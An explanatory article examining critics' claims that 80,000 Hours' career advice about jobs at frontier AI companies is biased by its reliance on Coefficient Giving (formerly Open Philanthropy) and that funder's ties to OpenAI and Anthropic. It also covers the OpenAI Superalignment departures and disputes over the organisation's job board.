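# Criticism that funding and company ties bias 80,000 Hours' AI career advice

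## 80,000 Hours and the question of working at AI companies

80,000 Hours is a London-based nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do as much good as they can with their careers. It came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good, and it now focuses mostly on the risks of advanced AI. Some of its advice is about jobs at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. 80,000 Hours thinks some of its readers should work at these companies, even though it also thinks one of them could cause a catastrophe.

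Some critics of that combination think the advice is wrong. Others attribute it to money and personal connections, citing links between the AI companies and people and organizations close to 80,000 Hours, including its largest donor, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025). In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) made a similar charge against the whole effective altruism movement, arguing that it has "grown too close to AI companies".

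### From a student lecture to an AI organisation

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours at Oxford in 2011, when they were wondering what to do with their own careers. People who wanted to help others were usually told to consider teaching, medicine or charity work, and the two found no advice comparing these with options such as research or politics. They presented their early ideas in a lecture that February. Several people in the audience changed their career plans, and several asked them to start an organisation. The project gained a full-time team in 2012. Its name refers to the number of hours in a 40-year career, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week.

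80,000 Hours now has more than 50 full-time staff. It publishes articles on global problems and career paths, a podcast of long interviews, and documentary-style videos about AI. It also runs a public job board of vacancies it has selected, gives one-to-one advice to some of the people who apply for it, and has a headhunting service that introduces candidates to hiring managers. All of this is free to users, and the organisation accepts no advertising money or corporate sponsorship, which rules out the most direct kind of bias, where an employer pays for favourable treatment.

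By 80,000 Hours' own count, its website had reached more than 10 million readers and its advisers had spoken to over 7,500 people by early 2026. More than 3,000 people had reported changing their career plans significantly because of it and expecting to do more good as a result. These figures show that its advice influences people's career plans, but they are a poor guide to how many people it has sent to AI companies, because they cover every field the organisation has worked on and rely on what users chose to report.

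### Why join a company you think is dangerous?

Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill or disempower most of humanity has an obvious reason to apply to a frontier AI company, because that is where the models are. A researcher there can experiment on systems that outsiders have not seen, with more computing power and colleagues who know how the systems were built. Someone drafting the rules for releasing a model can talk to the engineers who will have to follow them.

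80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) sets out these advantages and adds a larger one: a responsible company at the front of the field can establish habits that its rivals copy. Its example is Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks within a year. Working at such a company also builds career capital, meaning the skills, connections and credentials that help someone do more good later, and few employers offer a young AI researcher as much of it.

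The main argument against joining AI companies is that doing so could speed up AI development. These companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. If nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, anything that helps a company build them sooner leaves less time to find out. Competition makes this worse, because one company's progress pushes the others to hurry. People who fully accept this argument often conclude that nobody should do work that accelerates AI until a credible safety plan exists, and many of them favour a pause.

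A narrower worry is that if most people who care about safety work for a few companies, fewer are left for the governments and nonprofits that are supposed to check those companies. Employing a respected safety researcher may also give a company more public trust than it deserves. And an employee who arrived as a sceptic may stop being one without hearing a good argument, because their friendships, salary and shares come to depend on the company doing well.

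Applicants sometimes respond to this with replaceability, the argument that taking a job changes little because someone else would have done it. 80,000 Hours finds the argument weak, and its reasoning is sound. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better causes more harm.

Jobs at AI companies differ in how they affect AI risk. Safety roles aim directly at reducing catastrophic risks from AI. They include alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and securing model weights, the files of learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. Capabilities roles mainly make AI models more powerful, for instance by training larger ones or improving their design. Sales, fundraising and communications staff do neither kind of work directly, but they help the company grow, which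 funds the next model. 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up progress towards AGI, so at best a small share of the vacancies suit someone who wants to make AI safer.

The two kinds of role also overlap more than their labels suggest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique, but it also made models much more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. People who want safety roles may also end up in other jobs without meaning to, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for other jobs instead. Even a safety role is only worth having if the employer lets the person in it do the work.

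### OpenAI, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI began a public test of that last condition in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models.

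In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he had been dishonest. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. He had reportedly said that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI" (Fortune 2025, citing the journalist Karen Hao). Employees threatened to leave, Altman appeared willing to take them to OpenAI's partner Microsoft, and the company took him back within days. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He and several of the other directors who had removed Altman gave up their board seats.

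Safety staff began leaving soon afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April 2024 and later said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Sutskever announced on 14 May that he was leaving. Leike resigned the same week, and on 17 May he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then dissolved Superalignment and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Cullen O'Keefe and William Saunders had also resigned, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* counted at least seven departures since November. By August, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who once worked on long-term risks had left (Fortune, 2024).

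Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. One added that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or next to nothing until the fourth year. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike had already made the central complaint under his own name. Five of the sources said the shortage was worst after the fight over Altman, while another remembered it from the team's earliest days. A later New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised, put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%.

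The resignations also revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Employees risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay, if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later criticised OpenAI or acknowledged that the clause existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to The Decoder, he said the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

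After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's equity, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained documents containing such terms, signed by Altman and other executives. His signature casts doubt on his account, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the outcry. Until then, outsiders who judged the company by its former staff's public statements were relying on people with a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

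Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike for his work and replied that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. In June, a group of whistleblowers accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first, as covered in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. OpenAI also set up another group, mission alignment, in 2024. It later dissolved that one too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

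An OpenAI team led by a cofounder and backed by a public promise could not get the resources it needed. People considering a safety role could hardly avoid finding this discouraging, since a new recruit would have had far less leverage. Some readers of 80,000 Hours concluded that it should stop listing jobs at OpenAI.

But the people who left did not all draw the same lesson. In his farewell statement, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024). Leike went to Anthropic to do what Fortune (2024) called "basically the same job". His complaint was evidently about OpenAI, and he still thought a frontier AI company was the right place for his research.

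### The turn to AGI in March 2025

Ten months after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, 80,000 Hours decided that its staff would spend more of their time on AI. Bowerman's *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced the change on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 March. Risks from AI had been at the top of the organisation's list of problems since 2016 and stayed there.

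80,000 Hours gave three reasons for focusing more on AGI. AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its team would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms that would govern AGI, so there was still a chance to influence them. And 80,000 Hours had an audience it could direct towards the problem, provided it moved quickly. It has since softened the first reason. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* now reads "within the next decade", and a note explains that the organisation considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

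After the shift, 80,000 Hours did more headhunting for AI roles, put more effort into promoting such roles on its job board, and did little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI. Older articles on subjects such as nuclear weapons and factory farming stayed online, and the job board still listed other vacancies, though with a higher bar for including them.

One commenter on the announcement wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under a separate name and keep the old organisation as a broad entry point for people who had not settled on a cause. A staff member replied that a separate site remained possible, but that the existing website did not convey how urgent the staff believed the problem to be, and they wanted to be honest about that. On its strategy page, 80,000 Hours still describes itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it would change course if it decided another problem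 was more pressing.

The shift was not a recommendation to join AI companies. Government institutes, think tanks and nonprofit research groups also hire people to work on AI risk, and 80,000 Hours named AI companies in its announcement as places where someone could do "a large amount of accidental harm". But the shift did make mistakes in the advice more serious. Misjudging one employer matters less when an organisation spreads its readers across a dozen problems than when it steers most of them towards a single field where a few companies offer much of the best-equipped and best-paid work.

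### Three different claims

People who accuse 80,000 Hours of bias are often making several accusations at once, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

1. The advice is mistaken. This is a claim about AI companies and the people who join them: that those who follow the advice do more harm than good, or less good than they would have done elsewhere. It could be true even if everyone at 80,000 Hours were perfectly sincere and had no connection with the industry.
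2. The presentation misleads. Here the question is what a reader comes away believing. A careful article full of warnings does little for someone who only ever sees a company's name on a list of recommended jobs.
3. Funding or ties are the cause. To establish this, a critic has to show more than a donor with connections and a conclusion that suits those connections. The critic has to show that 80,000 Hours would have advised differently without them, which is much harder, because many people with no stake in any AI company also believe that safety researchers should work inside one.

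## The money and personal ties, and how they could bias advice

80,000 Hours depends heavily on one grantmaker, whose leaders have had close links first with OpenAI and then with Anthropic. Both organizations have disclosed much of this themselves. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the funding and links change the advice.

### How much comes from one donor

According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, the organisation had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026. It reports donations in brackets, and its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, is listed at "over £20 million", with donations in every year from 2017 to 2026 except 2021. Coefficient Giving gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The next largest donor is anonymous and gave between £1 million and £2 million.

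In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's public list showed 13 grants to 80,000 Hours, worth $39.4 million in total. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £30 million, or two thirds of everything 80,000 Hours had ever received. The list stops in early 2025, so it excludes any later grants. Coefficient Giving's share is therefore higher than the 44% or so it would be if it had given exactly £20 million.

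The table below compares those grants with the yearly income in 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts*.

| Year | Income ($m) | Open Philanthropy grants ($m) | Grants as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.03 | 1.13 | 55% |
| 2018 | 1.63 | 0.51 | 31% |
| 2019 | 7.18 | 4.80 | 67% |
| 2020 | 5.21 | 3.46 | 66% |
| 2021 | 1.21 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 4.72 | 4.25 | 90% |
| 2023 | 17.80 | 15.92 | 89% |
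| 2024 | 12.74 | 6.60 | 52% |
| 2017–2024 | 52.52 | 36.66 | 70% |

The yearly percentages are rough, because a grant dated in one year may have reached 80,000 Hours in the next. The 70% figure for the whole period is more reliable.

Open Philanthropy was more cautious at the start. It gave 80,000 Hours $1,125,000 for general support and wrote that it expected to recommend a second grant in early 2018 (Open Philanthropy, 2017). That grant would be the smallest of three amounts: $1.25 million, the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, and the amount needed to bring its bank balance to $3.75 million. Open Philanthropy would therefore at most match the other donors. It expected the formula to produce between $750,000 and $1.25 million, but in the end gave $510,000.

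In 2023 Open Philanthropy made five grants totaling about $11 million for general support and $4.9 million for marketing. A rule requiring other donors to match these grants would have blocked them, since all other donors together gave only around $2 million that year. Open Philanthropy gave another $6.6 million in October 2024, and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025. 80,000 Hours could probably lose any other donor without much trouble, but losing Open Philanthropy would force it to shrink.

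### Links with OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were advising Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

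The arrangement drew criticism at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI's real gain was approval, because Open Philanthropy was "aligning itself socially with OpenAI". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* remembered the seat as a friendly invitation from Sam Altman, not a sale. Either way, Open Philanthropy had staked some of its reputation on OpenAI. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

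By then the Amodeis had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky, now married to Daniela, had already left Open Philanthropy when he joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a "member of technical staff" (Fortune, 2025). Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy for years, explained his own move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

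Moskovitz also has a financial link to Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an automatically compiled profile, lists him as an investor in the company's first two funding rounds and estimates his stake at 0.8% to 2.5%. At the $380 billion valuation Anthropic reached in February 2026, that would be worth $3 billion to $9.5 billion, though the estimate is too rough to rely on. According to the same profile, he and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. They can no longer get richer from that part, but if Anthropic's value rises, they could still have more to give away. Open Philanthropy listed both of them on its governing boards.

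People also move between 80,000 Hours and its funder. Alex Lawsen managed advisers at 80,000 Hours before joining Open Philanthropy in August 2023. According to Coefficient Giving's page *Alex Lawsen*, he now works on the governance of AI companies and sits on 80,000 Hours' board. Anna Weldon, another of the five directors listed in 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*, used to run the funder's internal operations. The website's deputy editor and the head of business operations have also worked for Coefficient Giving.

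The direct links with AI companies are weaker. None of the five directors is listed as working at an AI company, and one works for the UK government's AI Security Institute. But Rohin Shah, who co-leads the alignment team at Google DeepMind, is an external adviser.

### Who blames the money?

The best-known critics of the job board object to how OpenAI has behaved and to listings that didn't warn applicants about it. Their criticism doesn't depend on who funds 80,000 Hours.

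Critics who do blame money or ties usually have a broader target than 80,000 Hours. Williams criticised effective altruism as a whole, and Hoffman was writing about the funder. Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum worry that the movement will go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more harshly, or favour policies that suit Anthropic, because people close to the movement hold large amounts of Anthropic stock. To apply these arguments to 80,000 Hours, a critic would also have to explain how a donor's connections would affect a careers article.

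### Fear of losing a grant

Funding could change 80,000 Hours' advice even if nobody at the funder asks for anything. For example, a writer might conclude that nobody should work at Anthropic, but soften the article because they expect the funder to dislike that conclusion and cut the next grant. The money would have changed the advice even if the writer was wrong about how the funder would react.

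One critic of Open Philanthropy said, roughly, that nobody would tell its grantees what to say, but those who failed to take the hint would see their funding shrink. The critic thought it had become safe to criticise OpenAI after the 2023 fight over Altman, when the funder no longer had a relationship to protect, but that criticising Anthropic was still slightly risky. Open Philanthropy's staff have replied to speculation of this kind that they turn down the great majority of proposals, for many reasons, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from a rejection.

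If this fear shapes the advice, 80,000 Hours would be gentlest with whichever company its funder is closest to, and franker about that company if the two became less close. It would also be franker when it had more savings. Between 2017 and 2024 it took in about $15.6 million more than it spent, enough for a year and a half at its 2025 budget of $10.4 million. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 said it was "not currently fundraising". So the fear was probably fairly weak in 2025, though a year and a half is not long for an organisation with 50 staff to replace its main donor.

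The one grant that Open Philanthropy explained in detail suggests a different pressure, to produce career changes. In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to check how many people 80,000 Hours had hired, how much it had raised, whether its writing was good, and above all how many career changes it had caused, weighted by their value. It did not ask how 80,000 Hours treated any AI company. It also complained that some of the organisation's documents seemed "salesy" and claimed too much credit. Even without personal ties to the Amodeis, a funder that counts career changes gives an adviser a reason to get people into jobs, and AI companies have plenty of jobs.

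### Choosing grantees who already agree

A funder can also shape advice without changing anyone's mind, by giving money to people it already agrees with. Those people can then hire more staff and reach more readers than the people it disagrees with.

80,000 Hours already had AI at the top of its list of problems in 2016, before Open Philanthropy's $1,125,000 grant. Its staff then grew from the equivalent of about 7 full-time employees in 2017 to 31 in 2024. This timing suggests that the funding affected the organisation's size more than its opinion of AI. A careers service that told everyone to stay out of AI companies might have found no donor willing to fund that much growth.

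If the funder chooses groups that already share its views, the staff will be sincere and their views will change little after each grant, so searching for emails in which the funder pressures an editor would be a waste of time. Evidence of this selection would have to come from the applicants the funder rejected, and from comparing how much money goes to groups that oppose working at AI companies with how much goes to groups that accept it.

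### Shared friends and expert sources

This problem would remain even without Coefficient Giving's funding, because writers who want to know what it is like to work at an AI company naturally ask people they know, many of whom work at one.

80,000 Hours based its career review of frontier AI companies partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts. It thanks Shah for feedback on the article, and four of the eight podcast episodes it recommends there are interviews with people at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Leaving out people at the companies would make the advice worse, because they know things that outsiders do not. The other four episodes are interviews with people outside the companies, and 80,000 Hours also thanks Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a site that grades the companies on safety.

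A narrow circle probably gives some objections less attention than they deserve. Writers would deal carefully with the doubts of worried insiders, such as whether a particular safety team gets enough compute, but spend less time on the doubts of people who would never take the job. 80,000 Hours understands the danger, since it tells readers who join an AI company to "keep friends outside your company". The same advice makes sense for 80,000 Hours itself, because its funder, directors and sources mostly come from one movement.

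### Financial stakes and Anthropic's future donors

The stakes disclosed so far belong to Moskovitz and Daniela Amodei, not to anyone who writes for 80,000 Hours. For their shares to affect the advice, the owners would have to influence the funder, which would then have to influence 80,000 Hours through grants or friendships. Nobody has publicly shown that this indirect influence occurs.

Owning shares can still affect an honest person's judgement. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argued that when the risks are unclear, "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization". The comment was about powerful people with extreme conflicts of interest, so it is more relevant to people who decide which AI projects get money than to a careers adviser in London.

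In 2026 the worry shifted from current donors to future ones. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported on the fortunes that Anthropic's staff plan to donate. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Coefficient Giving is well placed to advise on or handle some of the money. Organisations that might receive it remember FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 led to demands that charities return their grants. One interviewee told Transformer that charities would not face such demands over donated shares that employees had earned legitimately, even if the AI industry crashed.

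But safe money can still come with a conflict of interest. If Anthropic's employees become the main donors to the groups that are supposed to check Anthropic, those groups may find it harder to recommend that the company stop. This could happen without any donor demanding it, because employees who believe in Anthropic would give more to organisations that share this belief.

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a test of this worry. If it is right, within five years money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The contributor also pointed out that the employees disagree with one another and that governments now fund safety work too.

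For 80,000 Hours, this is mostly a question about the future. Donations that arrive in 2027 cannot explain an article from 2023, although the hope of receiving them could affect what 80,000 Hours publishes now. If it does, the likely result is coverage that favors Anthropic, increasingly so as the company's shares gain value, but not Google DeepMind.

### Or they just agree

80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving may simply believe the same things. Both grew up within effective altruism, and people in both concluded years ago that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who believes this, and also thinks safety researchers need access to the best models, will recommend some jobs at AI companies no matter who funds the advice. Shared beliefs also explain why staff move between the two organisations and why some end up at Anthropic.

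Much of the evidence is consistent with either bias or sincere belief. Moskovitz's shares and Karnofsky's marriage could explain a preference for Anthropic over OpenAI after May 2024, but so could the resignations of OpenAI's safety staff. A better test is whether 80,000 Hours criticises Anthropic as firmly as it has criticised other companies for the same conduct. Its staff would probably do so if they were following their beliefs, and make excuses for Anthropic if they feared losing a grant or hoped for a donation.

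Selection by the funder is different, because it requires shared beliefs. A critic can accept that everyone at 80,000 Hours is sincere and still object that one couple's fortune has given a disputed opinion much more reach than its rivals. That is a fair complaint about how philanthropy works, but it does not show that the opinion is wrong.

### Conflict rules and disclosures

Open Philanthropy, the funder, has a written policy on conflicts of interest. According to its public summary, staff who investigate grants must list relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and update the list at least once a year. Open Philanthropy's lawyers decide how to handle each serious conflict. They can have the person disclose it to whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the person from the matter. Staff may not trade shares in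 companies on a restricted list.

Lawsen would have to declare his links if he handled a grant to 80,000 Hours. He probably doesn't, since he works on AI company governance and the grants come from a different programme. But the policy is about fairness in the funder's decisions, and its public summary has no rules on what a grantee publishes or what Moskovitz may own while he sits on the board.

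80,000 Hours has published less about its own conflicts of interest. It became independent of its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, in April 2025 and expected this to bring more "legal, financial, and reputational independence", but its largest donor stayed the same. When 80,000 Hours (2025) introduced its new boards, it named each member's employer but gave no rule for when a director or writer with a conflict should step aside.

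80,000 Hours states that it has not accepted donations from companies "in exchange for promotion", which is narrower than refusing all company money. Its list of donors includes Alameda Research, the trading firm of FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which gave $50,000 so that 80,000 Hours could take part in its nonprofit programme. No frontier AI company is on the list, but several donors are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any of them own shares in one.

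The most specific disclosure is in a footnote to the career review, next to a link to an article by Karnofsky. In it, 80,000 Hours explains that he co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours deserves credit for this frankness, but the footnote omits that Karnofsky himself works at Anthropic. It uses a name the funder adopted ten months after he started there, so it was written or edited after he joined. The footnote is also attached to only one link, and a reader who never opens it will not learn that the organisation assessing Anthropic has a funder with these ties.

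Disclosure helps when readers can act on it. Someone who knows about Karnofsky's marriage can read his article more sceptically and look for a second opinion, though they will have to guess how sceptical to be. Disclosure helps much less when writers rely on a narrow circle of sources, because readers cannot see which objections the writers never heard. It also does not help a careers service that failed to find a funder. Reducing those two problems would take more large donors with different views, and reviewers from outside effective altruism who think the advice is wrong.

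## The job board and the dispute over listing OpenAI and Anthropic

Several critics who tolerated 80,000 Hours' article on working at AI companies have objected to the organization's job board, where visitors may never see the article's warnings.

### How a vacancy gets onto the board

80,000 Hours lists jobs that let people work directly on problems it considers pressing, or that build career capital for doing so later. Many jobs do both. Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of employers and take suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. According to 80,000 Hours, a reviewer who knows the employer and the type of role normally spends less than a minute on the details. Reviewers spend longer on unfamiliar employers, sometimes with help from an outside expert.

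In a minute, 80,000 Hours staff can tell a security engineering job from a sales job, but they can't find out whether a safety team gets the computing power it needs. Their decision to list a job at an AI company must therefore depend mostly on the employer's job description and on what they already believe about the employer.

80,000 Hours says in the job board's FAQ that it endorses the roles it lists, not the organisations. It calls a listing a "positive signal" and a job's absence a "neutral signal". It thinks it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm "for the greater good". But it will list harmless or useful jobs at an organisation that does harm overall, and it advises people to take one only if it seems significantly better than their other options.

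Visitors have to look for all this. At the top of its *Jobs* page in August 2026, 80,000 Hours described the vacancies as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career". Visitors can hide the career development jobs or see only "highlighted roles", and three of the four ways to sort the list use a staff rating. Someone who just scrolls through the list could easily assume that 80,000 Hours approves of the employers, which critics call implied endorsement.

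### Early complaints

In 2022 Caleb, the head of the grantmaker EA Funds, complained in *The 80k job board has too much variance* that the jobs ranged from some of the best he knew of to a few that were probably harmful. He wanted the jobs split into separate boards by how strongly 80,000 Hours endorsed each organisation. Staff had told him they avoided this mainly to manage relationships with the organisations. This account is second-hand and applies to every employer on the board, but it describes a more direct route to bias than any involving the funder, because staff who need employers' goodwill have a reason not to grade them publicly.

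Yonatan Cale, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, had used the board for years without realising that it listed some jobs mainly for career capital. Cale had never noticed the line under the title that mentioned this, and ran a Twitter poll in September 2022 to see whether others had. Of the 140 voters, 55% said they had not known and that it was important. Each of the other answers got about 15%.

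The poll cannot show what share of the board's users were mistaken, because only people who saw Cale's question and chose to answer it voted, and Cale had told them in the question that there was "no way to tell which is which". But 55% of the 140 voters, or 77 people, made the mistake, and many of them were presumably familiar with effective altruism, so it wasn't limited to one careless reader. The poll also showed that people can miss a disclosure placed directly under a title.

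Cale worried most about jobs that 80,000 Hours listed at harmful organisations in the hope that someone would improve the organisation from inside. The employer's advertisement would not mention that hope, so a recruit might just help the organisation with its existing plans.

80,000 Hours at first said it wasn't feasible to mark how much each job was listed for impact or for career capital, because nearly every job offered some of both. It then rewrote its explanations and added a career development label and a filter. In September 2023, Cale said the criticism was mostly resolved, and Caleb later added a note to *The 80k job board has too much variance* saying that changes to the interface had largely addressed his concerns.

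On 20 August 2026 Cale added in another note that the board looked "misleading again", but gave no details. The label and filter still existed. Barnes, who runs the board, has denied that they are hidden, because each such job carries the label and a commonly used menu explains it. That is a fair answer to anyone who says the information is missing, but it doesn't help people who don't know there is a distinction to look for, which was Cale's original problem.

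In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen emailed 80,000 Hours to complain about jobs at AI companies that it had filed under AI safety. They included an IT support engineer at OpenAI and a technical product manager at Anthropic, who would prototype products for customers. Applicants got no warning about either company's part in the race to build more capable models. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, for a software engineer, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had at first.

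Ellen raised the issue publicly in February 2024, saying little else had changed. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that working at an AI company could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. Conor Barnes added that the company descriptions had linked to the career review since June 2023, but that staff had accidentally deleted the links a few weeks earlier. Staff restored the links and removed another listing Ellen had questioned, for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic.

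In early 2024, 80,000 Hours was openly recommending some jobs at AI companies that had nothing to do with safety. Ellen had found listings that followed this policy, along with a couple that 80,000 Hours could not defend even under it.

### Raemon's case against OpenAI

The larger dispute began on 3 July 2024, less than two months after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) listed OpenAI's broken promise of computing power, its secret agreements with departing staff, a former director's account of Sam Altman misleading the board, and former employees' public and private doubts about safety.

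Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need a plan, sound judgement about which research helps with safety, and the ability to get on with managers without adopting their views. Raemon argued that a public job board cannot select for these qualities, so effective altruist organisations should stop recruiting for OpenAI for free, though they could still publish long articles weighing up whether to join.

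Barnes replied within two hours, agreeing that OpenAI had been manipulative and admitting a loss of confidence that it would prioritise the most important safety work. But Barnes said the board did not exist to endorse organisations. Since the news about OpenAI, 80,000 Hours had cut its listings there to information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the company's vacancies. Barnes defended listing the security jobs by arguing that even a reckless company would not want its models stolen, and that the world is better off if they aren't. Raemon disagreed only weakly about the security jobs, so most of the argument was over the safety jobs.

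Barnes described the jobs that 80,000 Hours had dropped as "more tangentially safety-related". Ellen correctly objected that this left out the earlier policy, quoting Hilton's statement from February. Ellen also counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board, but didn't say how many were safety roles. Raemon opposed listing Anthropic too, but thought the case "somewhat less clear" and guessed that a warning might be enough there.

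### Two versions of a warning

When the argument started, the board's description of OpenAI ended with a statement that the company was in the news over its safety work. One commenter, Peter Barnett, found this misleading and far too positive if it was meant to refer to the departures. Barnes admitted neglecting the text, replaced it on 5 July, and revised it again on 8 August. The table compares the two new versions, which are both preserved on Raemon's page.

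| Subject | 5 July 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The company | "a leading AI research and product company" | "a frontier AI research and product company" |
| Its safety work | "teams working on alignment, policy, and security" | unchanged |
| The listed jobs | "We recommend specific positions" that "may be high impact" | "We post specific opportunities" that "may be high impact" |
| Its other jobs | "do not necessarily recommend" them | unchanged |
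| The linked career review | "considerations around working at a leading AI company" | "concerns about doing harm by working at a frontier AI company" |
| Treatment of staff | nothing | "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices" |

Raemon had suggested "frontier" because "leading" sounded like praise. Replacing "considerations" with "concerns about doing harm" was a bigger improvement because it made clear what the linked article warned about. Barnes made the same change for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The change from "recommend" to "post" is odd because it made 80,000 Hours sound less committed to the jobs it had picked, even though it says it endorses the roles it lists.

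"HR practices" was a very mild term for threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. The phrase linked to a Washington Post article about clauses that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the update but thought a warning to a friend should focus on the threat to people's equity.

Neither version mentioned the missing computing power or the safety researchers who had left because they no longer trusted the company. Barnes kept the text short so that people would read it and then follow the links. That is sensible, but a sentence about the computing power could have been as short as the one about HR. In late July another commenter, Linda Linsefors, looked for the warning and could not find it.

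### Can the board recognise a safety role?

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product or capabilities work as safety work. If OpenAI did this, 80,000 Hours could follow its new policy strictly and still send people to jobs that make models more powerful.

Raemon tested the idea on an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher. The duties included writing code to train models and running experiments on them. OpenAI wanted people who were keen to "push the frontiers" of what language models could do and who hoped to keep powerful AI under human control. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that this was really a capabilities role, and asked how 80,000 Hours would know if it was.

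Barnes responded by looking at the team, which OpenAI described as working on making AI systems follow human intentions even when people could no longer supervise them directly. Barnes was more cautious about another team, Safety Systems, because its safety work might blend into product work, and said that 80,000 Hours already rejected some OpenAI jobs with safety in the description. But Barnes did not expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Barnes would count it against a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to something less focused on safety.

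These tests are useful because outsiders can apply them, but they are slow. A recruit could spend a year on a team before the team failed them. They would also have done little to expose the trouble at Superalignment, because its stated goal was exactly what 80,000 Hours wanted, and an honest description of a team's purpose doesn't show whether the company will let it do the work. Raemon added that managers might sincerely but wrongly believe that improving today's models was good preparation for controlling much stronger ones.

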